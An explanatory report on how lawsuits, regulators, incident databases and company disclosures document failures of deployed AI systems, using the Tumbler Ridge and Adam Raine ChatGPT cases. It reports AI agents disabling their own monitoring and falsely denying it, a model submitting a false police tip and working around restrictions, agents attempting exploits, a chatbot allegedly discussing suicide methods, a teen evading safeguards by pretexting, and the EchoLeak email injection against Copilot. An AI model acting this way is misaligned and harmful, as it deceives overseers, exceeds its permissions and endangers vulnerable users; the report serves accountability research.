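# Lawsuits, regulators and incident databases as evidence of what deployed AI models did

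## What counts as evidence of a model failure, and who holds it

A model failure is behaviour of a deployed AI system that caused harm, or could have, and that its developer did not intend or had said it would prevent. When a system harms someone in ordinary use, evidence of what happened reaches people outside the company that runs it through only a few channels. Volunteers and researchers collect news stories and submissions in incident databases. Injured people and governments file lawsuits. Regulators demand documents, and some laws require companies to report certain failures themselves.

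Outsiders need lawsuits, regulators and incident databases because the company usually holds the best records. After a car crash, an engineer working for the victim's family can take the wreck apart. But a chatbot runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it from one week to the next, so someone who types the same question a month later may get a different answer from a different model.

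### The records behind one conversation

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned her account the previous June, but she had opened another and kept using the chatbot, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors, relatives of the dead and the provincial government are now suing OpenAI. ChatGPT's role is still in dispute, though the two accounts of it given here could both be true. The magazine *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. OpenAI has told the court that the chatbot refused over 1,800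 of her prompts and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

The obvious record to ask for is the conversation log, which shows what the user typed and what the model answered, with times and account data. OpenAI holds the complete set. Parts of a log can also survive on the user's phone or computer, where family or police can get them. After the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that its investigators were going through electronic devices and online activity, and that OpenAI had contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). By December 2026 the plaintiffs also had the full logs and had attached them to a filing.

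A log shows the words on the screen but little about the system that produced them. An investigator also needs the model version that was running that day and its hidden instructions, which are the text a developer puts before every conversation and the user never sees. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the plaintiffs name the version as GPT-4o. OpenAI is the party that can confirm the version for each message.

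Developers also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan conversations for forbidden content and flag them for review. OpenAI has confirmed that "automated tools and human investigations" identified the account in June 2025, in a statement that appears in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The company holds the flags and its internal test results, though outside testers may have copies of some results. It also holds staff messages, but the people who wrote them can talk about them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it. Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the usage totals: how many people used the model, how many conversations they had, and how many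 of those resembled the one at issue.

### Four questions

People usually argue about whether a model failure happened, how often it happens, why it happened, or what the company knew. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

A complete and authentic log settles whether a model did what is alleged, but an excerpt from either side leaves the question open. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, both sides rely on the same conversations, and OpenAI complains that the plaintiffs quote them "selectively". Bot Mutiny, following the news site TechCrunch, notes that this defence does not necessarily deny what the chatbot did.

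Measuring how often a model fails requires a denominator, the total number of uses, users or conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 1,800 refusals, but Bot Mutiny doesn't report how many risky prompts she sent. The refusal rate would be 90% if she sent 2,000 and 9% if she sent 20,000. Measuring failures across all users is harder because of selection, the process by which some failures enter a source and others do not. A massacre brings one person's conversations before a judge. Similar conversations that were not followed by violence stay on the company's servers, as do those the model handled well, so a count of lawsuits can't be converted into a failure rate.

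The dispute over why centres on updates that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say the updates made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI responds that, after a run of cautious replies, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to OpenAI. This is consistent with the updates having made the model stricter, but it is one user's reaction, selected by OpenAI. A better test would run her old prompts on the versions from before and after the updates, each with the hidden instructions it had at the time. An outsider would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to run this test.

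A company might have known that a user was dangerous, or that its model was answering such users badly, and public argument tends to confuse the two. The June 2025 flag and the staff debate are good evidence that OpenAI knew the user was dangerous. But the flag was raised by what she typed, so it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI had read the model's replies and seen a fault in the product. If someone had, the evidence would most likely be in staff messages and test results.

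### The channels compared

Evidence about one company can come through several channels at once. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from the same stretch of October 2026. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints hardly amount to eight separate findings. Florida's attorney general had earlier announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

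The table splits the lawsuit into three rows, because its stages differ so much in what they yield.

| Channel | Who starts it | What it can compel | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Anyone who submits a report; editors who collect news stories | Nothing | Everyone |
| Lawsuit: complaint | An injured person, a family, a government | A formal response, but no documents yet | Everyone, apart from sealed passages |
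| Lawsuit: discovery | Either side in the case | Documents, data and sworn testimony | The parties, their lawyers and experts |
| Lawsuit: unsealing | A party, or an outsider such as a newspaper | Nothing new; it opens papers that the court already has | Everyone |
| Regulator's inquiry | An agency or attorney general | Documents and answers, within the office's legal powers | The office; others if it publishes or sues |
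| Mandatory report | The company, when a failure meets the legal definition | The facts that the rule lists | The authority; others if the rule provides for it |

### How a US civil case runs

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant allegedly did and which laws that broke. A complaint proves nothing by itself. One of the first Tumbler Ridge complaints, from April 2026, alleges that an OpenAI safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose only to deactivate the account. At this stage that is still an allegation, even where it matches press reports.

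The defendant's usual reply is a motion to dismiss. For that motion, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer any remedy. OpenAI can therefore argue that it has no duty to warn of the kind that binds a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, and respond to most of the quotations later. It had filed dozens of motions by 18 September, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Bot Mutiny dates OpenAI's motion to dismiss to 7 December, but according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company had filed that motion weeks earlier and only a less redacted copy came out on the 7th. The defendants have also argued *forum non conveniens*, meaning that a court elsewhere is the better place for the case.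 If a judge grants either kind of motion, the plaintiffs may never reach the next stage.

That stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to testify and to hand over documents and data, and can subpoena outsiders. The material must be relevant and the burden proportionate. A party may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made for legal advice, under a rule called privilege. Most other legal systems let a claimant demand much less. In much of continental Europe, a claimant must identify the particular document and show why it matters, and has no general right to question the other side's employees under oath before trial.

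The national opioid litigation shows how discovery works. About 1,300 cities, counties, tribes and other public bodies sued the makers, distributors and sellers of prescription opioids. They subpoenaed the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for data from ARCOS, a database that tracks controlled drugs from the factory to the pharmacy or hospital. The DEA objected that disclosure would interfere with law enforcement. The trial judge, Dan Polster, rejected the objection because the data was more than three years old and consisted of business records that the companies had to submit by law. He ordered the DEA to produce figures for six states for 2006 to 2014, and later for all states. The plaintiffs used the data to add companies they had not known about and drop others they had sued by mistake, according to the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019).

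None of this reached the public, because the court had issued a protective order, which limits who may see material handed over in discovery. The order restricted the ARCOS data to the litigation and to law enforcement, and provided for its return to the DEA afterwards. Two news publishers, HD Media and the Washington Post, then asked three of the suing counties for the data under state public-records laws. Polster refused, and extended the refusal to any such request made to any of the 1,300 plaintiffs. The federal rules require "good cause" for a protective order, meaning a concrete reason for secrecy. In June 2019 the appeal court held that Polster had abused his discretion in finding good cause, struck down the order and told him to reconsider. The two sides had largely agreed on the disputed terms without anybody showing good cause for them. In the *Denver Law Review*, Gustavo Ribeiro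 describes judges "rubber-stamping" such agreed orders as a general habit.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. This motion is useful to outsiders because the lawyers have to put their best documents before the court to win or defeat it, and anyone can read those documents unless a judge allows them to be sealed. Any remaining claims go to trial or settle. Trials are public, and even Polster's protective order was to lift at trial for any document a party introduced, unless the court ordered otherwise. A settlement usually comes with no finding on what happened.

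### Lawsuits as a source of information

Lawyers tend to describe tort suits, which are brought over wrongs such as negligence, as a way of moving money from defendants to the people they injured. In *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts* (2021), the law professors Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav argue that the suits also bring out information, which may do as much for safety as the damages. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, explains that plaintiffs' lawyers have the motive and the legal tools to get incriminating records out of a company, so regulators learn what to regulate and customers learn what to avoid.

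A clear example is the General Motors ignition switch. Lance Cooper, a lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, traced a fault in her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt to the switch. His work led to the discovery of a cover-up at the company and the recall of some 8.7 million vehicles. Melton's parents were the first of many to sue over GM cars that shut off while being driven, according to the University of Georgia's *New book explains how mass tort suits may benefit everyone except victims*.

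The opioid data, their other modern example, supports a slightly different lesson because the lawsuit uncovered data that already existed. A law had required companies to report the figures in the ARCOS database for years, while the DEA kept them confidential. The plaintiffs obtained the data from the agency by subpoena, and the newspapers won an appeal that removed the order keeping it from everyone else. Without the reporting law, there would have been no such database to subpoena.

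Burch and Lahav acknowledge a weakness in their theory. Defendants can pay plaintiffs extra to keep embarrassing information secret, which they call a "secrecy premium". Some plaintiffs refuse it. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School settled with the gunmaker Remington in 2022 for $73 million and thousands of pages of internal documents, and their lawyer said they could have settled sooner without the documents. It is hard to ask every injured family to do the same, and plaintiffs also have their own privacy to protect. Burch and Lahav propose that judges fit each confidentiality order to the public interest at stake instead of applying one rule to all cases.

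Success stories are also a biased sample, since nobody can cite the documents that stayed hidden. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) gives a better idea of how often evidence stays hidden. Reuters examined the 115 biggest defective-product cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them.

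Trials would make much of that evidence public, but they have become very rare. Engstrom counts 2,228 trials among the 311,520 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2019, or 0.7 percent. For the year to September 2025, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* lists 1,681 trials among 407,379 cases, or 0.4 percent. About 93 percent of those cases ended before the pretrial stage.

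The number of trials has also fallen sharply, from 9,263 in 1990, when the rate was 4.3 percent, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The lower percentage therefore isn't just the result of more mass-injury filings, though one category of personal-injury suits accounts for 162,125 of the 2025 cases. Even these counts include more than full trials, because the courts count any contested hearing with evidence as a trial. In the health-care and pharmaceutical injury category, for suits under state law between citizens of different states, 13,617 cases ended in 2025 and one of them reached trial. These tables exclude state courts, where some of the AI cases are.

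Discovery also reaches only records that somebody made, and no change in secrecy rules would fix that. *The Knowledge Remedy*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that a defendant often has an interest in never studying the risks of its product, and that plaintiffs cannot afford to do the studies themselves. This is less of a problem when the question is what a chatbot told one person, provided the company kept the conversation. But a company can avoid knowing how often the model gives such answers by not counting them.

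## Searching incident databases and company disclosures

Incident databases are the easiest place to look for model failures, because a search is free, takes minutes and doesn't require a lawyer. The three best-known databases add entries in quite different ways, which affects how strong each entry is as evidence.

### How an entry comes to exist

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and a human editor accepts or rejects it based on whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Because experts disagree about what counts as AI, the database relies on a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

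Editors decide by hand whether an accepted story becomes a new numbered incident or is filed under an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes an early incident in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. The incident's summary mentions 24 workers in hospital. The news stories filed under it add that 54 needed treatment and that one was in critical condition, so the articles are worth reading too. Once stories are matched, people and software sort the incidents by type of risk, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

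The AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider, because a controversy can qualify without an accident. The entries are in a public Google Sheet with columns for country, sector, technology, purpose and issue, but only premium members can see the data on harms.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Under the method introduced in November 2024, one of OpenAI's smaller language models discards irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model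 then labels the individual articles, and the event takes the label given to the majority. Another model writes the title, summary and harm labels from three articles. Software then compares the summary with the ten most similar existing summaries, and a model decides whether to merge the events. The pipeline collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

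### Sizes, and why growth is hard to read

The newest incident on the AI Incident Database home page in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. At that time, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, about ten times as many. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

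The AI Incident Database is growing faster. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes a roundup every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and the next roundup (2026) covers 108. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and another 210 in the following three and a half months. In TIME, Booth (2026) used the database to report that AI incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024.

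But part of this growth comes from the editors' choices. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led the editors to search the local press for older cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

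The OECD counter stood at about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026, but the OECD page showed about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September. Merged or deleted entries could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the difference between the totals on two dates isn't a count of new failures. Many entries are also not model failures. In November 2026, the monitor's incidents included Qantas outsourcing 850 jobs, and its hazards included Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

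To see how far the definitions differ, Agarwal and Nene submitted a test incident to AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, downloaded the public data of both and compared the columns. Only six fields matched: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). They examined six AIAAIC entries and found three that might not be incidents under a stricter definition, including the training of an Adobe image generator on competitors' pictures. They could not reliably tell from either database how severe an incident was. They also found that four named people had submitted about half of everything in the AI Incident Database, and that its main sources were American and European newspapers.

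Finding nothing in an incident database is weak evidence that nothing happened, because a failure may have occurred in a language the database's editors don't read, or to someone who never spoke to a journalist.

### One death in two databases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The case has one entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1192* (2025). The OECD monitor has at least three:

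- *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025)
- *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025)
- *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026)

The four-day window probably explains the repetition, since each new round of coverage, coming months later, looks like a new event. A count of OECD entries would therefore include this death three times.

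| What an investigator wants | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the text | A named editor | Nobody; a language model wrote it |
| Date of death | 11 April 2025 | Not given |
| Model | GPT-4o | "ChatGPT" in the summaries |
| Type of harm | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | "Physical (death)"; two entries add "Psychological" |
| Severity | No field | "AI incident" in two entries, missing in the third |
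| Company's reply | Link to an OpenAI blog post | A sentence in two of the three summaries |
| Conversation log | No field | No field |
| Hidden instructions and safety flags | No field | No field |
| Total conversations, for a rate | No field | No field |

Fields that are filled in also need checking. The three OECD entries list different industries for the same death: the first lists consumer services and healthcare, the second only consumer services, and the third media and social platforms. One article under the November entry is about how retailers advertise to AI shopping assistants. The AI Incident Database lists eight reports, but two are the same BBC story at two web addresses, and a third is about another family's daughter.

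The difference in wording matters more. Atherton's entry uses "allegedly" and "reportedly" throughout because most of it comes from a lawsuit. In the OECD's November entry, the language model wrote that the chatbot's answers "directly contributed to the harm", right below a summary in which OpenAI denies responsibility. No court had found that they did. The model had only news stories to work from and stated an allegation as fact, so it would be wrong to quote the OECD label as an official finding.

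Still, the entries are useful as an index. A researcher who reads Incident 1192 learns within minutes who sued whom and when, which version of the model was allegedly involved, and that an amended complaint alleges OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide. The next step is to get the complaint itself.

### What it takes to explain a failure

To explain why a model failed, an investigator needs the information missing from the bottom rows of the table. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what such an explanation requires for an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. They trace failures to three sources. The developer may have built or trained the system badly, the task or surroundings may have made failure likely, or the agent may have misread or mishandled the situation.

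To tell these apart, they argue, an investigator needs three sets of records:

- **Activity logs** extend the conversation log to everything that went into and came out of each part of the system, such as the web pages the agent read and any written reasoning it produced.
- **System details** include the exact version, its settings and a log of recent changes. Sometimes the investigator also needs access to the model itself, to rerun the event.
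- **Tool information** covers which programs and accounts the agent could use, with what permissions, and what errors came back.

Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Outside researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public notices describe what happened, but they don't show whether Copilot failed to detect the attack or detected it and followed the instructions anyway. Those faults need different repairs, so without the logs and the details of the repair, an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

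Ezell and colleagues find that neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor collects any of the three sets, because both work from published news. Even people who can get a model's written reasoning can't fully rely on it, because it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its answer.

### Companies rarely answer

The AI Incident Database has tried to fill the gap by asking companies. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses. To qualify, a response must at least acknowledge the incident directly. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined these responses in *From Incidents to Insights*. Their March 2025 download of the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted all the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then read every report on the 48 incidents with a tagged response.

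Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only about five (3 percent) met the database's own definition. Most of the others recorded how victims, schools or legislators had reacted, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had asked for comment. The few that qualified included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler. Even these expressed an intention to improve without explaining what had gone wrong.

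Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when the same organisation had built and deployed the system, even though the responsible company is obvious in such cases. These incidents made up 45 percent of the total but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school drew 21 tagged responses, as parents, police and politicians stepped in, although nobody knew who had made the images. Richards and colleagues stress that these are small numbers from a skewed collection, and the tags mostly measure public reaction. Still, the findings show that an outsider can't count on a company to complete the record just because the entry names it.

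McGregor's explanation is that plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find in discovery a careful written account of how a product hurt someone, so the companies that understand their failures best have the most reason not to record them as "incidents". Many keep bug reports and user complaints instead. An outsider who asks for "incident reports" may therefore get little, even when user complaints contain the same facts.

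### Cases that developers publish themselves

In 2026 two leading developers began to publish reports of their models' failures. By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a week earlier, reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and staff use. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

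In one of those cases, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

A database built on news could hardly have caught this, because nobody was hurt and the people who ran the website saw it as one more piece of spam. Only someone with Anthropic's records could connect it to a model. Anthropic can also use its records to find patterns across cases, and it found that Claude had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Later in October, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Someone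 had to compare the denial with a log of what the agent did to know it was false.

However, the companies chose which cases to publish, which limits what the collection can prove. OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, which could mean that its agents behaved worse then, that staff searched those months more thoroughly, or that later cases were still under review. Calculating a failure rate from the nineteen cases would also require the number of agent runs OpenAI searched and an estimate of how many failures the search misses.

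When a company discloses an embarrassing event, the disclosure is good evidence that the event took place, because the company has little to gain from inventing it. Its claims that the effects were minimal or the cause benign need independent support, because the company benefits if people believe them.

Those affected by a model's actions can confirm only what happened to them. The Philadelphia police can confirm that a tip arrived, but not why the model sent it. Those affected also need to know that something happened, and after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, the government went months without being told. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns agents that attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch knew what had happened to its site and published its own account, but it named no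 models because it had not independently verified which were involved.

### What aviation offers in return for candour

Supporters of voluntary reporting usually point to aviation, and its history supports their case. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

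The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names and publishes the rest. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to penalise anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years.

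AI has no equivalent of this bargain. The volunteers who run the AI Incident Database are independent, like NASA, but they cannot offer immunity, so an engineer who reports a failure to them risks losing a job and gets nothing in return. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a channel that removes identifying details so that engineers could report without fear. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft on the same routes, while a detailed report about a chatbot could point to one of a handful of companies, and perhaps to one small team.

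Aviation is candid about its failures partly because investigators can compel disclosure. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not anyone volunteers information, and it can take the flight recorders. The confidential scheme handles near misses. A faithful copy of that scheme for AI would cover the false police tip but not Adam Raine's death, and AI has no standing agency to investigate such deaths.

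McGregor wants AI to have aviation's blameless culture, but in the meantime advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it could also make the failures harder to prove, because a company has a better chance of claiming privilege over incident records if it routes them through lawyers.

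## Reading a lawsuit's complaint and the reply to it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam's death. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), the family's law firm quotes many of his chats with ChatGPT, but it also offers its own calculations, guesses about what went on inside OpenAI, and argument. These often share a sentence, so it makes little sense to ask whether the complaint as a whole is reliable. A reader has to grade the statements one at a time:

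1. **Alleged.** One side asserts it. Lawyers write "upon information and belief" for things their client doesn't know first-hand. In the Raines' complaint the phrase covers everything except the parents' own acts and experiences.
2. **Documented.** The filing attaches the document as an exhibit, or quotes it closely enough for someone to check. This establishes what the document contains, but not what the lawyers conclude from it.
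3. **Admitted.** The other side accepts the point. An admission in a formal court filing normally binds the company in that case, while a company can still try to explain away a blog post.
4. **Found.** A judge or jury has weighed the evidence and decided. A ruling that lets a case go ahead doesn't qualify, because the judge has only assumed that the plaintiff's facts are true.

The answer, the defendant's formal reply to the complaint, is the place to look for admissions. In federal court the defendant must respond to each allegation, and any factual allegation it doesn't deny generally counts as admitted, so a reader can compare the two documents to see what is no longer in dispute. But California's state courts usually let a defendant deny an entire complaint in one sentence, unless the plaintiff swore that the complaint was true. OpenAI did this in the Raine case, according to *OpenAI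 Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

Admissions then have to come from elsewhere. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that some of its safeguards might not kick in during longer conversations, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness by late August. It doesn't show that the company knew in April, when Adam died, or that the weakness explains the replies he got.

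### What the quoted chats establish

If a quotation in the complaint is genuine, ChatGPT produced those words. One dangerous reply is enough to show that the model failed, even if its other replies were good. In the last exchange the complaint quotes, Adam sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT acknowledged what they were for but still discussed whether they would work.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". As in the Tumbler Ridge cases, this objection is not a denial that the chatbot wrote the quoted words.

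The complaint quotes some of ChatGPT's replies twice, which shows how the lawyers selected from them. Adam had written that he found it calming to know he could commit suicide. In the opening summary, ChatGPT replies that many people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". The longer version, several pages later, begins by acknowledging that such feelings are hard to share and telling him that he is not alone. The summary also cuts short a sentence from the final exchange, leaving out a qualification that appears in the longer quotation. Both cuts make the chatbot look worse, though neither omitted passage advises him to get help. The longer quotation from the final exchange still has gaps, which the lawyers mark with ellipses.

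Edelson PC also concedes that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" when Adam asked about methods. Both sides therefore accept that the chatbot referred him to help at least sometimes. The quotations can't show how often it did so, what was said between the quoted messages, or whether the replies caused his death.

### Checking the complaint's numbers

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The complaint describes this as "six times more often", which is the correct ratio. It also states that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50 percent confidence and 23 with over 90 percent. So 196 of the flagged messages, slightly more than half, scored 50 percent or less. The passage doesn't specify whether the 377 include messages from ChatGPT.

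Edelson PC describes a rise from two or three flagged messages a week in December to over 20 a week by April. A steady rise between those figures would total a little over 200 messages, well short of 377. The total could reach 377 only if the weekly number passed 20 long before April or rose far above 20.

A bigger problem is that the source of the numbers is unclear. The lawyers present them as "what OpenAI's own systems recorded", but that passage cites no exhibit, and they filed the complaint before they could have obtained OpenAI's records through discovery. They attribute one score to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside software developers, so they may have run Adam's messages through it themselves after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems stored or what anyone there saw at the time.

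Elsewhere the complaint is openly hypothetical, claiming that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs. The 377 flags remain an allegation about what OpenAI knew until the company hands over its moderation records.

According to the complaint, the Moderation API scored Adam's last photograph at 0 percent for self-harm risk. That score supports the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were bad, but it weakens the claim that they alerted the company that night.

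The family's claims about OpenAI's written rules are easier to check, because OpenAI publishes the rules and anyone with the old versions can compare the wording and dates. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusal with an instruction to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", and that on 12 February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content". Proving the alleged motive, keeping users engaged, would take internal documents. The complaint also says that Adam's use rose sharply after the February change, but the timing alone doesn't show that the change caused the rise.

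### OpenAI's answer, and how both counts can be true

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo noted that it was not yet on the court's website, so outsiders at first had to rely on the few reporters who had seen it. Such accounts can contain mistakes. For example, MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) wrongly puts Raine's death in 2024.

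Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that a "full reading" of the chat history showed the chatbot had not caused his death. OpenAI also pointed to messages in which he described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used ChatGPT.

The log can show that he typed this, but it is not a medical history. Both sides can use the statement, because earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, while his mention of them gave the chatbot information about how vulnerable he was.

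OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, as quoted in BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI denies liability in US teen suicide case, cites misuse of ChatGPT*. His parents acknowledge that he got around warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". The two sides seem to agree on what he did here, but disagree about whether the user or the maker is at fault when a 16-year-old can talk his way past a safeguard.

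The *Washington Post* published a third set of numbers that December. According to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*, ChatGPT had issued 74 warnings against suicide and referred 243 times to the method Adam eventually used. Currier (2025) quotes the *Post* as explaining that the family's lawyers had shared their analysis of Adam's account with its reporters, so the numbers don't come from a neutral party.

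The count of 74 alerts and OpenAI's "more than 100" can both be correct. According to Storyboard18, the lower figure covers alerts giving the suicide hotline, while OpenAI's also includes advice to turn to "trusted individuals". ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide are compatible with both figures. Each time it recommends the US hotline by its full name, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, it adds to that count. A chatbot also tends to write much longer messages than its user, so some of the six-to-one ratio of ChatGPT's mentions to the user's would probably appear even in a log of good replies.

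A more useful count would take every message in which Adam disclosed a plan or asked about a method, and record whether ChatGPT refused, referred him to help, supplied what he asked for, or both referred him to help and supplied it. This requires the full transcripts, which OpenAI gave to the court under seal. OpenAI reported on 17 December that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

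In an order dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with 11 others as Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination puts separate lawsuits with common questions before one judge. OpenAI supported it and the Raines opposed it. Murphy froze all 12 cases until a judge took charge of the group, and barred motions about discovery in the meantime.

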